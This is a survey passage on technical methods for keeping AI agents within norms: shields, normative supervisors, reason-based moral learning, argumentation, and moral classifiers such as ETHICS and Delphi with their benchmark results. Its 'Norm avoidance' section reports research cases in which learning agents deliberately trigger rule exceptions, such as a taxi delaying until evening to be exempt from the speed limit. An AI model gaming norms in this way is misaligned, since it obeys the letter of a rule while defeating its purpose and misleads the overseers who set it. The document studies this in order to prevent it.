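*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure that starts with a working shield and uses new data to propose a larger set of permitted situations. It adopts the larger set only if that set passes a test on separate data. This avoids treating unknown situations as safe, but someone has to supply the first shield.

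### When the shield cannot see everything

The shield also needs the agent's current state as an input. Pranger and Könighofer cite work by Carr and colleagues from 2023 that extends shields to agents with incomplete information. A simple, cautious approach is to allow only actions that would be safe in every state the agent might be in. Suppose the gauge on the water tank can be wrong by 2 litres in either direction. A reading of 93 might mean 95, so the shield has to forbid opening the valve above a reading of 91. It also has to forbid closing the valve below a reading of 6, and a less accurate gauge would leave the agent even fewer choices.

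A robot in unfamiliar surroundings has a related problem, because it discovers obstacles only as it gets close to them, and each new obstacle changes the specification. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) designed a shield for this case in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. The shield covers a small square around the robot, divided into at least 400 cells. Any cell might contain an obstacle, so there are at least 2⁴⁰⁰ possible specifications, far too many to prepare for separately.

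They instead compute one shield for each cell in advance, as if that cell contained the only obstacle. When the robot detects several obstacles, the program combines the relevant shields and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. In some positions this leaves no action, for example when one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program then treats those positions as unsafe too and repeats the calculation until every remaining position has at least one allowed action.

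The robot also needs protection from whatever lies beyond the square, so Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside it as an obstacle. When the robot moves, it switches to a new shield only if its current position is safe under that shield, and otherwise keeps the old one. They prove that this keeps the robot safe as long as the obstacles do not move, a condition that a person walking through the room would break.

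Preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how finely the space was divided. Combining them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch. That is still slow for this robot, because its model has a time step of 0.1 seconds. The robot never hit anything in the tests but sometimes got stuck. Getting stuck does not violate the specification, which does not require the robot to reach its destination.

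This method suits norms that apply only in some places or at some times, if someone can list them all in advance.

### How large a problem a shield can handle

By mid-2026, researchers could compute shields for models with tens of thousands of states on ordinary hardware:

| Source | Problem | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Water tank | 602 game states | Under 1 second |
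| Heck and colleagues | Larger drone-delivery task | 87,000 states | Under 1 second to calculate the basic risks, then about 900 checks a second |
| Corsi and colleagues | Robot among unknown obstacles, finest grid | Tens of thousands of cells | 19 minutes of preparation, then up to a few seconds per step |
| Waga and colleagues | Self-driving car with a learned model | Not given in advance | Up to 2.5 hours of extra training time |

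These are the sizes that particular teams tested, not the limit of what is possible. But a faster computer helps less than one might expect, because the number of joint positions grows exponentially with the number of robots. One robot with 100 possible positions is a trivial problem, but three such robots have a million joint positions, and five have ten billion.

A good abstraction helps much more, because the shield's size depends on what the norm is about, not on how complicated the world is. The *Seaquest* shield needed only three quantities, although the screen was full of moving objects. The method therefore suits norms about a few measurable things, such as a water level, a distance or a closed door. It is much harder to apply to a norm about dignity or proportionate harm, because another component would first have to measure those.

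Shields remain rare in practice. Pranger and Könighofer write that their program, Tempest, is the only tool they know of that computes shields for environments that involve chance, and that it still handles only small state spaces. They have connected it to the software that most reinforcement learning researchers use. It also generates the model automatically for a set of simple grid worlds.

For anything else, an engineer still has to write the model in a specialised language, and must also write a function that translates each of the agent's observations into a state of the model. This function does the shield's labelling, and the proof assumes that its output is correct. If the function outputs 90 litres when the tank holds 96, the shield will allow the agent to open the valve.

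## Handling rules that conflict or have exceptions

A shield's specification describes what must never happen, such as a water tank overflowing, but has no instructions for what to do if it does. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) point out in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* that norms for people, by contrast, allow for people breaking them. A hospital that bans its delivery robot from the isolation ward may still want the robot to go in with a defibrillator. If the robot enters by mistake, the hospital will want it disinfected before it goes anywhere else.

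### Clashes, exceptions and second-best duties

Duties can conflict. In what Hatschka and colleagues call Plato's dilemma, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner when her child suddenly needs to go to hospital. Most people would say the hospital comes first, but a plain list of her two duties doesn't rank them. Standard deontic logic, the best-known formal system for obligation and permission, handles this even worse, because in it two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory.

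Rules also have exceptions. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a traffic law that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. A program needs a statement that turning right counts as proceeding, because otherwise the permission is not an exception to the ban. It also needs a definition of "safe", for instance that the car stays at least a metre from other objects. These "counts as" statements do part of the labelling, because they connect what the car does to the terms in the law.

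Some duties arise only after someone has broken another one. Suppose a cottage must not have a fence, but if it does have one, the fence must be white. Logicians call the second rule a contrary-to-duty obligation. An owner with a white fence is still breaking the first rule, and has only avoided breaking the second as well. Rewriting the second rule as an exception, "a fence is allowed if it is white", would change the meaning, because that owner would then be doing nothing wrong. Standard deontic logic cannot express the original two rules together. A white fence is a fence, so a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the first rule.

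Defeasible logic was designed for rules that usually hold. According to *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023), the conclusion of a defeasible rule typically follows unless there is evidence against it, and the logic can express exceptions, exceptions to exceptions and so on. Defeasible deontic logic applies this to duties:

| Element | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Turning right counts as proceeding | Always holds |
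| Defeasible rule | At a red light, do not proceed | Holds unless something overrides it |
| Defeater | If it is safe, turning right is permitted | Blocks the prohibition but cannot create a duty |
| Priority | The hospital outranks dinner | Decides between two rules that clash |

### How the normative supervisor reaches a verdict

In 2021 Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori built a checking module on this logic and called it a normative supervisor. Before each move it goes through four steps:

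1. A labelling function turns the current state into facts, such as where other objects are.
2. The supervisor combines these facts with the norms into a set of logical statements, called a theory. It adds that the agent can take only one action at a time, so a duty to do one thing forbids everything else.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle returns a list of conclusions, each tagged as provable or refutable. One conclusion might be that moving left is provably forbidden.
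4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent takes whichever remaining action it values most.

The prover's running time grows only linearly with the size of the theory. Unlike a shield, the supervisor doesn't need a model of how the environment behaves, but without one it can't predict what an action will lead to.

When every available action breaks a norm, the supervisor scores each action by how much of the set of norms it would violate and offers the agent only those that violate the least.

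The researchers tested the supervisor on the video game *Pac-Man*. Ghosts normally kill Pac-Man, but a power pellet frightens them and lets him eat them for extra points. The "vegan" version of the game forbids eating ghosts. Neufeld later derived the same ban from a more abstract duty to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, eating a ghost counts as eating a person, and moving into the same square as a frightened ghost counts as eating it. The prover can derive from these statements that a particular move is forbidden. A builder can change who counts as a person without rewriting the duty.

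In a maze with two ghosts, an ordinary trained agent ate about 1,670 ghosts in 1,000 games. With the supervisor on, it ate 43. It won about 91% of games either way, but its average score fell from 1,546 to 1,216 because ghosts are worth points. The supervisor can't always prevent Pac-Man from eating ghosts, since Pac-Man may get trapped between two frightened ghosts, or may reach a power pellet at the same moment as a ghost and eat both.

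Hatschka and colleagues replaced the prover with answer set programming, a method that searches for consistent combinations of statements and ranks them by which soft rules they break. Each soft rule has a level and a weight. Breaking a rule at a higher level is worse than breaking any number of rules below it, and the weights of broken rules at the same level add up. A builder can therefore rank the hospital strictly above dinner but let three small duties add up to a larger one. Winfield's consequence engines used either a strict order or a sum, and each caused problems when applied to everything.

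Hatschka and colleagues' version ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 vegan games, and its average running time was 6.7 seconds, compared with 10.1 for the original. It also handled a norm that changes during play, under which Pac-Man may not eat the orange ghost unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. However, they had to spell out the relative positions from which each move might lead to eating a ghost, and they acknowledge that even simple obligations can need many such constraints. A duty like "see to it that the child stays dry" would be harder still, because a robot would have to avoid splashing the child and also forecast rain so that it could keep the child indoors.

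### Using the supervisor during training

Because the supervisor checks one move at a time, it can intervene too late to be useful. Neufeld gives the example of a car on a road that leads through private property. If the supervisor stops the car only at the boundary, the car has to turn back, when it could have taken another route from the start.

Neufeld therefore also used the supervisor to penalise forbidden actions during training. The agent learns each action's expected score and expected violations separately. It then chooses the action with the highest expected score among those with the fewest expected violations.

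When the robot records violations separately from reward, the size of the penalty makes no difference, because doubling it doubles the violation value of every action and leaves their order the same. A penalty of 0.5 on the reward was too small to keep the hospital robot out of the ward. If the same penalty is recorded separately, the ward route has a violation value of −0.5 and the other two have 0, so the robot discards the ward route and goes round by the corridor.

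Neufeld also tried adding the two values together after multiplying the violations by a suitable weight. In a small maze with one ghost, both methods learned the same behaviour. After 9,000 training games, the agents played 1,000 test games:

| Penalties in training | Supervisor on during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
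| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

Adding the supervisor only after training removed the violations but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy that involved eating ghosts and had no good alternative when the supervisor blocked it. Penalties alone left 142 violations. Combining penalties with the supervisor gave the best score and the most wins, with almost as few violations as the supervisor alone. This is a good reason to train an agent with its check and then leave the check on.

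The advantage was smaller in the larger maze. The agent ate 43 ghosts with only the supervisor, 34 with only the penalties and 21 with both, and the difference between 43 and 34 could easily be due to chance. Those agents used the weighted sum, because under the strict ranking Pac-Man stayed at his starting point, where he could not break any rule. He did so because the strict ranking always puts compliance first, so even a tiny expected violation outweighs any possible score.

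Neufeld then gave Pac-Man explicit permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. An ordinary agent with the supervisor on ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones. The agent trained with penalties kept avoiding both. It couldn't learn to treat them differently because its inputs included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colours. When Neufeld added the colours, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. A builder who adds an exception to a norm therefore has to check that the agent, as well as the supervisor, receives the information the exception depends on.

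Contrary-to-duty obligations cause a further problem in training. Suppose a courier robot must hand a parcel to the addressee and, if it doesn't, must leave the parcel with a neighbour. It could also leave the parcel in the street. The duty to hand the parcel over forbids leaving it in either place, so both actions receive the same penalty, and the robot has no reason to prefer the neighbour. Neufeld suggests penalties that depend on how much of the set of norms an action violates.

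The training method also treats an agent as fully compliant if it obeys the higher-ranking of two conflicting norms. That seems right for a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital, but less so for an agent whose own earlier choices caused the conflict. Neufeld left open how to tell these cases apart.

### Guaranteeing a level of compliance

Penalties reduced violations in Neufeld's tests, but a builder could not have predicted by how much. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) let the builder set the minimum probability of meeting a requirement. A typical requirement is that the agent ought to ensure at least an 85% probability of reaching its goal without passing through a hazard.

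Makarova and Abbas's algorithm starts with a policy that meets the requirement and goes through the situations one at a time. In each, it considers only actions that keep the probability of success at or above the limit, and switches to a new action if that increases the reward. It stops when no single switch would increase the reward. They prove that the final policy meets the requirement and that no permitted change in one situation would improve it.

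The algorithm may miss a better policy if reaching it takes two changes at once. For example, a shortcut with two new turnings may bring no benefit until the robot takes both. In the tests, the algorithm found the best policy in a four-state problem, but for this reason it stopped at a worse one in a six-state problem. Makarova and Abbas then let it make some changes at random. With the best setting, it found the best policy for the hazard requirement in 42 of 100 runs.

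Both problems are small enough for a computer to try every policy, so the tests do not show how the method scales. The method also requires the probability of each outcome of each action, whereas a shield like the one for the water tank requires only a list of possible outcomes. It doesn't handle conflicts between norms, which Makarova and Abbas set aside for now. It suits a builder who has a good model and a few compatible requirements.

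### The bridge and the moral judge

Neufeld's supervisor requires someone to write all the norms and priorities in advance. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that can start with no rules and learn them from corrections.

The robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge between two shores. People wander and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless someone pulls them out in time. If the robot moves onto a part of the bridge where a person is standing, it pushes that person in. The robot therefore has reason to wait when someone is on the bridge and to attempt a rescue when someone is in the water.

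The robot can often act on both reasons. For example, it can pull someone out near its own shore while it waits for the bridge to clear. But if it can reach the drowning person only by crossing the occupied bridge, it needs a priority between the two reasons to choose which to act on.

A "moral judge", who can be a human observer, watches the robot and comments only when it does something wrong. The judge names the duty that the robot neglected and the fact that gave rise to it. If the robot starts with no rules, its training might go like this:

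| Situation | What the robot does | The judge's correction | What the robot adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the bridge | Drives on and pushes the person in | It should have waited, because someone was on the bridge | If someone is on the bridge, wait |
| Person drowning | Continues its delivery | It should have attempted a rescue, because someone was drowning | If someone is drowning, rescue them |
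| Both, and the robot can't do both | Picks a duty at random and waits | It should have attempted a rescue, because someone was drowning | Rescuing outranks waiting |

At each step, the robot builds a shield from its rules. It finds the duties that apply, drops any that a higher-ranking duty overrides, and allows only moves that could begin to fulfil the rest. In the third situation, before the correction, the duty to wait rules out only the move towards the bridge, so the robot may stand still, go sideways or move back. After the correction, the shield allows only moves that begin a rescue.

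The judge does not have to score how bad an action is, and can correct the robot in the way people normally criticise each other. The robot can also cite the fact it acted on. But it learns a priority only by getting a case wrong. If it had happened to choose the rescue in the third situation, the judge would have said nothing, and the robot might have waited the next time.

The robot applies a priority learned in one case to every other case. After the third correction, it will rescue a drowning person even if that means pushing three people off the bridge, because its rules do not consider how many people are affected. If a judge then gave it the opposite correction, each rule would outrank the other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work. They also assume that the robot already knows which moves could begin a rescue in every situation.

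The 2024 design was published without an evaluation. A follow-up, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), applies it in simulated bridge worlds and discusses a problem it calls "instance-specific overfitting in moral prioritization".

### Arguments about whether a norm applies

A single judge decides what counts as a mistake on the bridge. In Alcaraz's architecture, several interested parties contribute arguments about whether a norm applies. Each party has a computer model, called an avatar, that stores the party's arguments and a list of which arguments defeat others.

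In one example, an autonomous taxi has stopped on the road beside a nearly empty car park, although one norm forbids this. The taxi company's avatar argues that the vehicle, as a taxi, needs to let customers in and out. The police avatar replies that there is a parking space nearby.

The program first accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Nothing attacks the argument that there is a parking space nearby, so the program accepts it and rejects the taxi company's exception. The norm therefore applies, and the taxi has violated it. Without a space nearby, the exception would have held. The company's own avatar withdraws the exception when the taxi is off duty.

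If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties decides between them. If the ranking doesn't settle whether the norm applies, the program assumes that it does not. Arkin's governor has the opposite default: it refuses to fire unless a rule requires it to. Anyone using the program's architecture for a norm that protects people would probably want to reverse its default.

The program judges each move after the taxi has made it and reports any violation to the learner. As in Neufeld's method, the agent learns separate values for rewards and violations. In Alcaraz's worked example, stopping on the road for a customer is worth 100 and driving to the car park at 70 km/h is worth 80, but each involves an expected violation. Driving there at 50 km/h is worth 60, and driving there at 30 km/h is worth 40. Neither involves a violation, so the taxi drives at 50 km/h, which has the higher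 value of the two.

After training, the operator can remove the avatars, which keeps each party's arguments private and saves computing time. But then nothing checks the taxi's actions on the road. Neufeld's results suggest this is risky, because agents trained with penalties still broke the rules when the supervisor was off.

Alcaraz tested the design on a ten-by-ten grid. The taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a building without using the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road, unless an exception applied. Training took about ten minutes on a laptop. In the basic version, the taxi learned to commit no violations and scored 77 out of 79. It lost two points because its inputs did not show exactly when morning turned into day, a change that affects whether a taxi is on duty.

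In another version, an operator sometimes enforced the speed limit even when an exception applied, and the taxi learned to obey. In a third, Alcaraz let the taxi tolerate one expected violation, and it took a shortcut across the pavement. The tests compare only the strict and tolerant agents, so they show that the design works on a small problem but not that it works better than other designs.

### Norm avoidance

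In another version of the test, the taxi lost no points for the time it took to reach its passenger. It earned the highest possible reward, 140.5, with no violations, but it waited until evening to collect the passenger. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and late taxis were exempt from the speed limit.

Alcaraz uses the term norm avoidance for cases where an agent formally obeys a norm but defeats its purpose, for instance by deliberately creating an exception. People do this too. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, dog adoptions rose around the world, partly because owners were allowed out to walk their dogs. Someone who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, was not avoiding the lockdown rule.

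A similar problem arises in a version of *Pac-Man* where the agent may eat an orange ghost in self-defence if the ghost is right next to it. Eating ghosts also earns points, so the agent has an incentive to approach orange ghosts to make the exception apply. A ban without exceptions would not create this incentive. Rules with exceptions fit human norms better, but they also give a learning agent more ways to get around them.

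Alcaraz describes two cases in which an agent can acceptably use an exception, without this counting as avoidance. In the first, something outside the agent's control caused the exception, and the agent cannot reach its goal while following the norm. In the second, the agent caused the exception itself, but while pursuing a legitimate goal that it could not have reached otherwise. Taken literally, the formal definition requires both conditions at once. This would make some behaviour unacceptable that Alcaraz marks as correct in his own tests, so the tests make sense only if either condition is enough.

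To apply this, the program has to determine who caused the exception. It holds the agent responsible if the agent took an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. Alcaraz then proposes three methods, each of which ranks the agent's aims in a strict order. He tested them on six small cases:

| Method | Order of aims | Cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
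| Reward only | Highest reward | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | Fewest violations, then no use of exceptions the agent caused, then reward | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | As Lex, but reaching goals and following the norm wherever possible come before reward | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but the agent may use an exception it caused while properly pursuing another goal | 6 of 6 |

In one case, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. An agent that only maximizes reward waits at the stop to pick up extra passengers and then speeds. All three methods make it leave on time. In another, a car may drive on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the road, but it could also take a detour. Lex uses the pavement, because the car did not cause the obstacle, while Lex-C takes the detour.

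Lex-O and Lex-C give different answers in a case where a household may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has taken less than its ideal amount from a shared local supply. Taking less just to qualify is avoidance. But Alcaraz thinks a household that takes less because it is sharing with its neighbours should be free to buy, and only Lex-O allows this. He accepts that others may disagree, and on their view Lex-C gives the right answer throughout.

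Alcaraz built the six cases around his own definition of norm avoidance, and each has at most nine states and involves no chance. A perfect result therefore shows that the ranking captures his definition, but it doesn't show how often the ranking would prevent norm avoidance in a city. He did not report testing the ranking on the taxi that waited for evening.

Lex-C and Lex-O also depend on a list of the agent's goals, so whoever writes that list can change their verdicts. If serving a busy stop is one of the tram's goals, Alcaraz counts waiting there as legitimate. The tram must still keep to the speed limit, but only because it can make up the time by waiting less at the next stop. Without that option, Lex-O would let it wait and then speed.

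## Training a model to judge actions

Arkin's governor, Neufeld's supervisor and the robot on the bridge all apply norms that someone has stated explicitly. Instead of stating norms, developers of a moral classifier collect thousands of short descriptions of actions, ask people which are wrong, and train a language model to predict the answers.

### From people's answers to a threshold

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, published ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. Four of its five parts cover justice, duties, virtues and well-being. The fifth, commonsense morality, contains about 21,000 first-person accounts of what someone did. Hendrycks and colleagues later used it to train their artificial conscience for text adventure games. Making a classifier from this part takes five steps:

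1. Paid workers write short accounts in pairs, with similar wording. In one the narrator does something clearly wrong, and in the other something that is not clearly wrong.
2. Five other workers label each account, and the researchers keep it only if at least four agree.
3. The researchers take a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text and continue its training on the labelled accounts, a step known as fine-tuning. The model gives each account a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be wrong, and training moves the scores towards the labels.
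4. They test the model on accounts it has not seen.
5. Someone sets a threshold, and any action that scores above it counts as wrong.

In the third step, the usual measure of error for an action that people called wrong is −ln(score). A score of 0.37 gives an error of 0.99 and a score of 0.63 gives 0.46, so training raises the score as it reduces the error. A module with a threshold of 0.5 would block an action that scored 0.63 but not one that scored 0.37. With a threshold of 0.3 it would block both, and with 0.7 it would block neither.

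About half of the accounts are longer posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. They also told workers to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing. ETHICS therefore consists of clear cases, judged under ordinary assumptions. For example, "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have to do it. A low score means "not clearly wrong", which is weaker than "permitted".

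### Ordinary and difficult test items

These are the 2020 results for commonsense morality, as percentages of correct verdicts:

| Model | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 86.5 | 48.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned | 85.1 | 59.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 90.4 | 63.4 |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples in its prompt | 73.3 | 66.0 |

Hendrycks and colleagues built the hard test by training two small models on most of the data, measuring their errors on the rest, and repeating this with different splits. They kept the items with the largest errors. *Ethic-BERT* (2025), a later attempt to fine-tune BERT on ETHICS, describes these items as requiring deeper moral reasoning, but they were selected only because two small models got them wrong. Those models were compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which helps explain why BERT-base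 did worse than guessing and why GPT-3, a different kind of model, did better. Items with large errors are also more likely to be mislabelled. The 63.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often RoBERTa-large would be right in use, but it shows that the 90.4% depends on which items the testers pick.

The models were also bad at recognising cases on which people disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 Reddit posts that had split voters and checked whether the models were less certain about them. Given one contested post and one clear one, RoBERTa-large's scores could be used to identify the contested one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A builder could not have relied on the scores to find doubtful cases to send to a human.

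### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, opened a website where anyone could type in an action and get a moral verdict from Delphi, a model trained to judge actions. DARPA, which later paid for the work on autonomy readiness levels, was one of Delphi's funders. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) described the project in *Nature Machine Intelligence* more than three years after the website opened.

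Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines four existing datasets, including part of ETHICS. A program generated many of its 1.7 million judgements from others. For example, it turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and marked the new statement as one to disagree with. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It classifies an action as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and adds a phrase such as "it's rude".

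On held-out items from the Norm Bank, Delphi's answers matched crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Much of the gap probably comes from learning how the Norm Bank's workers label things. In the same study, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 82.8% once its prompt included some examples, and Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of its training data. Jiang and colleagues instead conclude that general language models have a limited moral sense and need explicit teaching.

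The researchers also wrote 259 situations that add context to a simple action, and Delphi beat GPT-3 on these by 16.1 percentage points. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

Members of the public soon found worse answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objected only when the amount reached $15 billion. Visitors got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Delphi also made mistakes about the law. Its developers, quoted in Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, said that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

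To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Adding "should" cut the overall figure to 0.2%. The original statements can also be read as descriptions of the world, so some of the errors may come from the wording. A module that used Delphi to block actions would still judge some statements differently depending on the wording.

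### Talat and colleagues' objections

A month after Delphi's launch, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) called the whole project a category error. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues developed this criticism and argued that such a model is "unsafe at any accuracy".

They object first to treating the average opinion as a norm. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be close because the ox has an actual weight. Moral questions have no such figure, and majorities can be wrong. In parts of Europe, most people are prejudiced against Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could reproduce those prejudices.

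Jiang and colleagues accept that crowds share prejudices. They present Delphi as half of a method proposed by the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls first proposed finding patterns in many people's judgements, and later added that principles of justice must correct those patterns. As a partial correction, Jiang and colleagues collected new judgements on 78,131 questions that visitors had asked on the website, many of them about gender and race. Retraining Delphi on these judgements reduced the disagreements over human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also cite evidence from several fields that people's moral systems have much in common.

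The criticism about averaging people's judgments applies less to ETHICS, which leaves out examples that people disagree about. But a classifier trained on ETHICS will still classify contested cases, even though its training data contains almost none.

Talat and colleagues also criticise Delphi for judging sentences without any surrounding situation. People make different choices when they face a dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it. Many of the labels aren't moral judgements. For example, drinking soy milk when allergic to soy is labelled "it's bad". Jiang and colleagues deliberately included social conventions because some psychologists see no clear line between conventions and morals. That is defensible as psychology, but a robot built on such labels might refuse an action merely because it is impolite.

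The two sides now largely agree about whose judgements Delphi reflects. Talat and colleagues pointed out that the annotators were overwhelmingly white and American, and that much of the text came from a single Reddit forum. The 2025 paper says that Delphi predicts the judgements of US participants, mainly educated white ones. As an example of what this leaves out, the paper notes that Delphi labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

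The deepest disagreement is over whether Delphi only describes opinions. Talat and colleagues argue that any system that outputs moral verdicts is prescribing, without the debate through which societies revise their norms. Jiang and colleagues answer that they don't endorse the judgements in their data and that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide people's everyday decisions. This is a reasonable defence of a research project, but it doesn't help someone who connects the model to a robot, because a module that blocks an action turns a prediction about opinions into a rule. Talat and colleagues would rather build safety features in directly, like seat belts, which protect people without any model of ethics. A shield that keeps a water tank from overflowing also works without one.

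### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose language models now judge many clear cases correctly without fine-tuning. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 and two open models on 400 items from each of three datasets, all of which also went into Delphi's training data:

| Dataset | GPT-5 | Llama | Qwen | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | 98.8% | 74.8% | 49.9% | 50% |
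| ETHICS, several parts | 67.4% | 58.4% | 59.9% | 50% |
| Social Chemistry, five possible answers | 51.9% | 56.8% | 50.2% | 20% |

The ETHICS score is lower than RoBERTa-large's 90.4%, but the two are not comparable because RoBERTa-large had trained on the dataset's own labels and its score covers only commonsense morality. The 2026 sample also includes the virtue items, on which all three models did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer. *JETHICS* (2025), which tested GPT-4o on a similar Japanese dataset, found a similar split. The model got over 90% of the commonsense items right but only 44.5% of the virtue items, where an answer counted only if it was right about every trait in a group. Recent models therefore do well at judging plain everyday wrongs, and lower scores often reflect how a dataset sorts and marks its answers.

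Small fine-tuned models are still useful. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compared them with large models on the simpler task of detecting whether a text has any moral content. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 6.7% of the texts with moral content but wrongly flagged 62.6% of those without it. A fine-tuned BERT missed 22.1% and wrongly flagged 22.5%. BERT also produces a score, so a builder can move the threshold to reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, which is impossible with a model that returns only a label.

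Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained small classifiers to steer game-playing agents. Each detects one type of wrongdoing, such as killing, stealing or deception, from the text of a scene and a possible action. The researchers discarded examples that the annotators disagreed on and trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy and caught 89.6% of the actions they were meant to detect.

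Harder questions may have no agreed answer to score against, but researchers can check whether models agree with each other. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 scenarios. All five gave the same verdict on 79. Madur reports agreement close to chance on the other 21, but this overstates the disagreement because those scenarios were selected for it. The figures imply that only one model dissented in about 15 of them.

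### How much the wording matters

Changing a single word could reverse the verdicts of early classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a fine-tuned BERT-base a sentence in which the narrator advised a woman to get sterilised "to improve the gene pool". The model put the probability that this was clearly wrong at 37%, but at 63% when "commanded" replaced "advised". Commanding is arguably worse than advising, but most people would call both wrong. The woman's name should make no difference, yet the probability was 55% when the narrator advised "Lauren" and 46% for "Ruth". With a threshold of 50%, either change reverses the verdict. Delphi had similar quirks. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi rated becoming a robot as "bad" and becoming a cyborg as "acceptable".

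Newer models give much more consistent verdicts when a case is merely reworded. Madur's five models each gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases, though ten pairs is a small sample. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded medical cases for three leading models and found that fewer than 9% of decisions changed. Repeating the cases with identical wording changed 3% of decisions, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

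Other changes to the text have larger effects. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 conflicts from the same Reddit forum that supplied ETHICS and collected more than 129,000 verdicts on altered versions from four models of 2024 and 2025. The models had to say who was at fault:

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same question asked again) | 8.3% |
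| An irrelevant detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| Point of view or forum-specific phrasing | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions or fixed list of verdicts | 55.0% |

The last figure is probably too high, because another model sorted the free-form answers into categories, and human raters agreed with its choices only about half the time. The two rows above it are more worrying, since neither change adds or removes any fact about the conflict. A builder can fix the format of the question and run all tests in that format. The surrounding application should stay the same too, because in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), changing a model's deployment context shifted its stated preferences about three times as much as paraphrasing did.

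A consistent verdict can still be wrong, however. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to give steadier moral verdicts. The training barely changed how often the model sided with whichever party told the story, from 45.3% of conflicts to 44.0%. This is a particular problem for a checking module, because the agent it checks may be the one that describes the action.

### Compared with writing rules

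A moral classifier is attractive mainly because nobody has to list the norms. Neufeld had to define what counts as eating a ghost, whereas a classifier scores the sentence "I ate the ghost" directly, so much of the labelling happens inside the model.

Some labelling still has to happen outside the classifier. In a text game the action is already a sentence, so Hendrycks and colleagues only had to put "I" in front of it. A hospital robot has motor commands and camera images, so another component must first describe what the robot is about to do. "I entered a room" and "I entered the isolation ward with a dirty trolley" might describe the same movement, but the classifier can judge only the description it receives.

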